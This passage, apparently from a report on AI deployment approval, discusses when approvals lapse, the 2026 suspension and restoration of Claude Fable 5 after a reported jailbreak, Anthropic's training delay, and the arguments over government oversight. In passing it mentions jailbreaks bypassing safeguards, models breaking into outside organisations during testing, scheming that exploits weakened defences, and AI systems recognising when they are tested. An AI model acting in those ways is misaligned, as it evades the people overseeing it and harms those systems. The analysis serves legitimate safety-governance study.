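Some events should prompt the approver to reconsider an approval before it expires. OpenAI's examples include further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Each event undermines a different part of the evidence, so the approver rarely has to repeat the whole assessment.

| What happened | Evidence that has lapsed | What to redo |
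|---|---|---|
| The model changed | Tests and operating record for any behaviour that the change could affect | Run the tests on the new version and compare it with a fixed reference model |
| The system gained tools or permissions | The analysis of what it can reach and how much damage it can do | List its accounts and connections again, try to exceed the limits, and test the new tasks |
| New kinds of user arrived | The argument that test cases resemble real ones, and any argument that users are trustworthy | Sample the new users' cases, and bring in a red team if some users may be hostile |
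| An incident occurred | The claim that it contradicts, and the detection rate if monitoring missed it | Find the cause, search old records for it, and try to reproduce it after the fix |
| An assumption failed | Every result that relied on it | Work out each result again without the assumption |
| Ability jumped | Claims that the model cannot do something, and escape tests by weaker models | Repeat the elicitation, or base the approval on safeguards instead |

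When the supplier replaces version 4.2 of the summariser, some people at the hospital will want to treat the new version as a routine update. Under the nuclear rule, they would have to justify this in writing, because replacement equipment needs its own qualification "unless there are sound reasons to the contrary". OpenAI uses lighter evaluations for some such changes to check whether a model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update. This saves work, provided the lighter tests could detect the change that matters.

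Better tools and instructions can make an unchanged model more capable, and safeguards can weaken. The external review of DeepMind's scheming case describes how an organisation that relies too much on AI may gradually let its own defences decline, leaving a weakness for a later model to exploit. The hospital will not see this decline in the summariser's test scores, so it has to audit the doctors.

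An incident does not always refute the claim. The hospital has accepted up to 20 omissions in six months, so it would be inconsistent to withdraw approval after one. It could agree before launch to suspend the summariser if the pharmacist finds four omissions in the first 1,000 summaries. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of four or more would be about 2%. The hospital should reopen the approval the first time an unexpected kind of failure happens, such as one patient's allergies appearing in another's summary, because the claim never covered it.

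### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably exist, since no developer could prevent them all.

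Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass the safeguards. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of this kind of export control.

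Anthropic gave much more detail about severity than the government did. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of its concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It objected that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases of frontier models.

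Anthropic gave more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026. The Amazon report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same one, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

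The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

The system had changed very little by then. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban* says that the underlying model was not fundamentally different, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the standoff to a single filter. The approver's evidence had changed more, and now included broader comparisons with weaker models, a measured block rate for the reported technique, and tests of both the old and new safeguards by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).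 Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both sets of safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The new filter is the least convincing reason for the second approval. If Anthropic was right about the technique's severity, it gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so blocking it added little protection. If the technique was dangerous, blocking it is little evidence that the safeguards would stop the next one. The comparisons and CAISI's tests are more relevant to whether Fable was safe enough to return. But they also support the original approval, since the weaker models already had these abilities on 9 June and CAISI's praise covered the old safeguards. The government may have had other reasons that it did not publish, and most of the technical account comes from a company with a large commercial interest in it.

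The Amazon report did not contradict Anthropic's launch claim, which allowed for narrow jailbreaks. The government evidently had a lower tolerance for them, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the reported technique would score low on at least the first two.

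The suspension also showed that a restriction can affect people it was not aimed at when a company cannot apply it precisely. Because of an order about foreign nationals, Americans lost access to Fable too, and partners lost access to Mythos 5, which they used to defend their systems. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw approval from one group has to build and test a way to do so before launch. The hospital also needs a fallback, including enough staff to write summaries by hand on the day the summariser stops.

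### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI reports that Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not to a specific incident.

There had been many incidents, though. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models during testing, as well as the attack on Hugging Face.

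Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring, and that smaller research projects will continue during the delay. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Press accounts differ on whether the delay also affects releases. The summary of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release, while WPXI mentions only a delay to training. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but adds that it had continued to release models in recent months. Business Today reports more narrowly that Anthropic put off general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting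 and preventing misuse improve. This account is easier to reconcile with the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, on 26 October, a delay of more than a month. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. The post accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its objection about verification is still sound, and Anthropic could meet it by letting an outside evaluator see the schedule and by publishing the conditions for starting training, such as a red team failing to steal the model's weights.

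Anthropic is also trying out a condition on internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work as soon as it approves the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. This could matter a lot, since a better method for finding a model's mistakes may also help to make the next model more capable.

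### Legal duties and government testing

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows what one developer believes it is obliged to document. The document serves as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. OpenAI also records the results for each covered model in what the act calls a transparency report. For the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI writes a model report and updates it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined.

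OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU, where its directors oversee systemic risk.

OpenAI's framework promises less outside checking than documentation, saying that the company "may" seek input from independent experts. The EU Code asks for independent evaluators before release but exempts models that qualify as similarly safe to an earlier one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for California's law in addition to its existing policy. A buyer should therefore ask which document the developer actually uses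 to make decisions.

In the United States, government testing before release concentrates on national security. Anthropic has promised designated agencies early access to models that materially advance the frontier in relevant areas, so the agencies can test the models' abilities and safeguards. It will also share significant jailbreaks and the new safeguards it builds in response. Anthropic says it wants to develop a voluntary common standard with government and industry.

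Such testing does not amount to approval. The government helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch and still restricted the model three days afterwards. Tests for hacking or weapons also would not measure how often a model leaves out an allergy, so a hospital needs its own file for that.

### The case for outside approval and the case against

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the United States should regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. Developers would have to submit models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development.

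The main argument for this is that developers judge their own work, while outsiders bear most of the harm if that judgement is wrong. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case add that confirmation bias can weaken even an honest argument. A legal requirement would also apply to the developer's competitors, which would remove one common excuse for relaxing safeguards. It could also make a delay enforceable, so the public would not have to rely on a company's word.

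Much of the argument against comes from the Fable case. The government used its power to stop a release but gave the developer no written details, and its order, which shut out every user, took 18 days to lift. Officials may also lean towards refusal, because the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits lost when they block one. Approval can also take too long. A three-month process for GPT-6 Astra would have finished after GPT-6.2 Astra was ready.

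The comparison with aviation has the same weaknesses as the nuclear one, because an AI system may change within weeks and may recognise when it is being tested. A regulator could end up checking a company's documents without learning much about how the system behaves. The company might then use the approval as a defence when its model causes harm, which is one reason Amodei says that compliance should not protect developers from liability.

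The case for outside approval is strongest for catastrophic harms, where a developer's mistake could be irreversible and buyers cannot check the developer's safety claim. It is much weaker for errors in discharge summaries, which the hospital can count itself. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. For a case like Fable's, that would mean an agreed severity scale, written reasons for an order, and a deadline for testing the fix.
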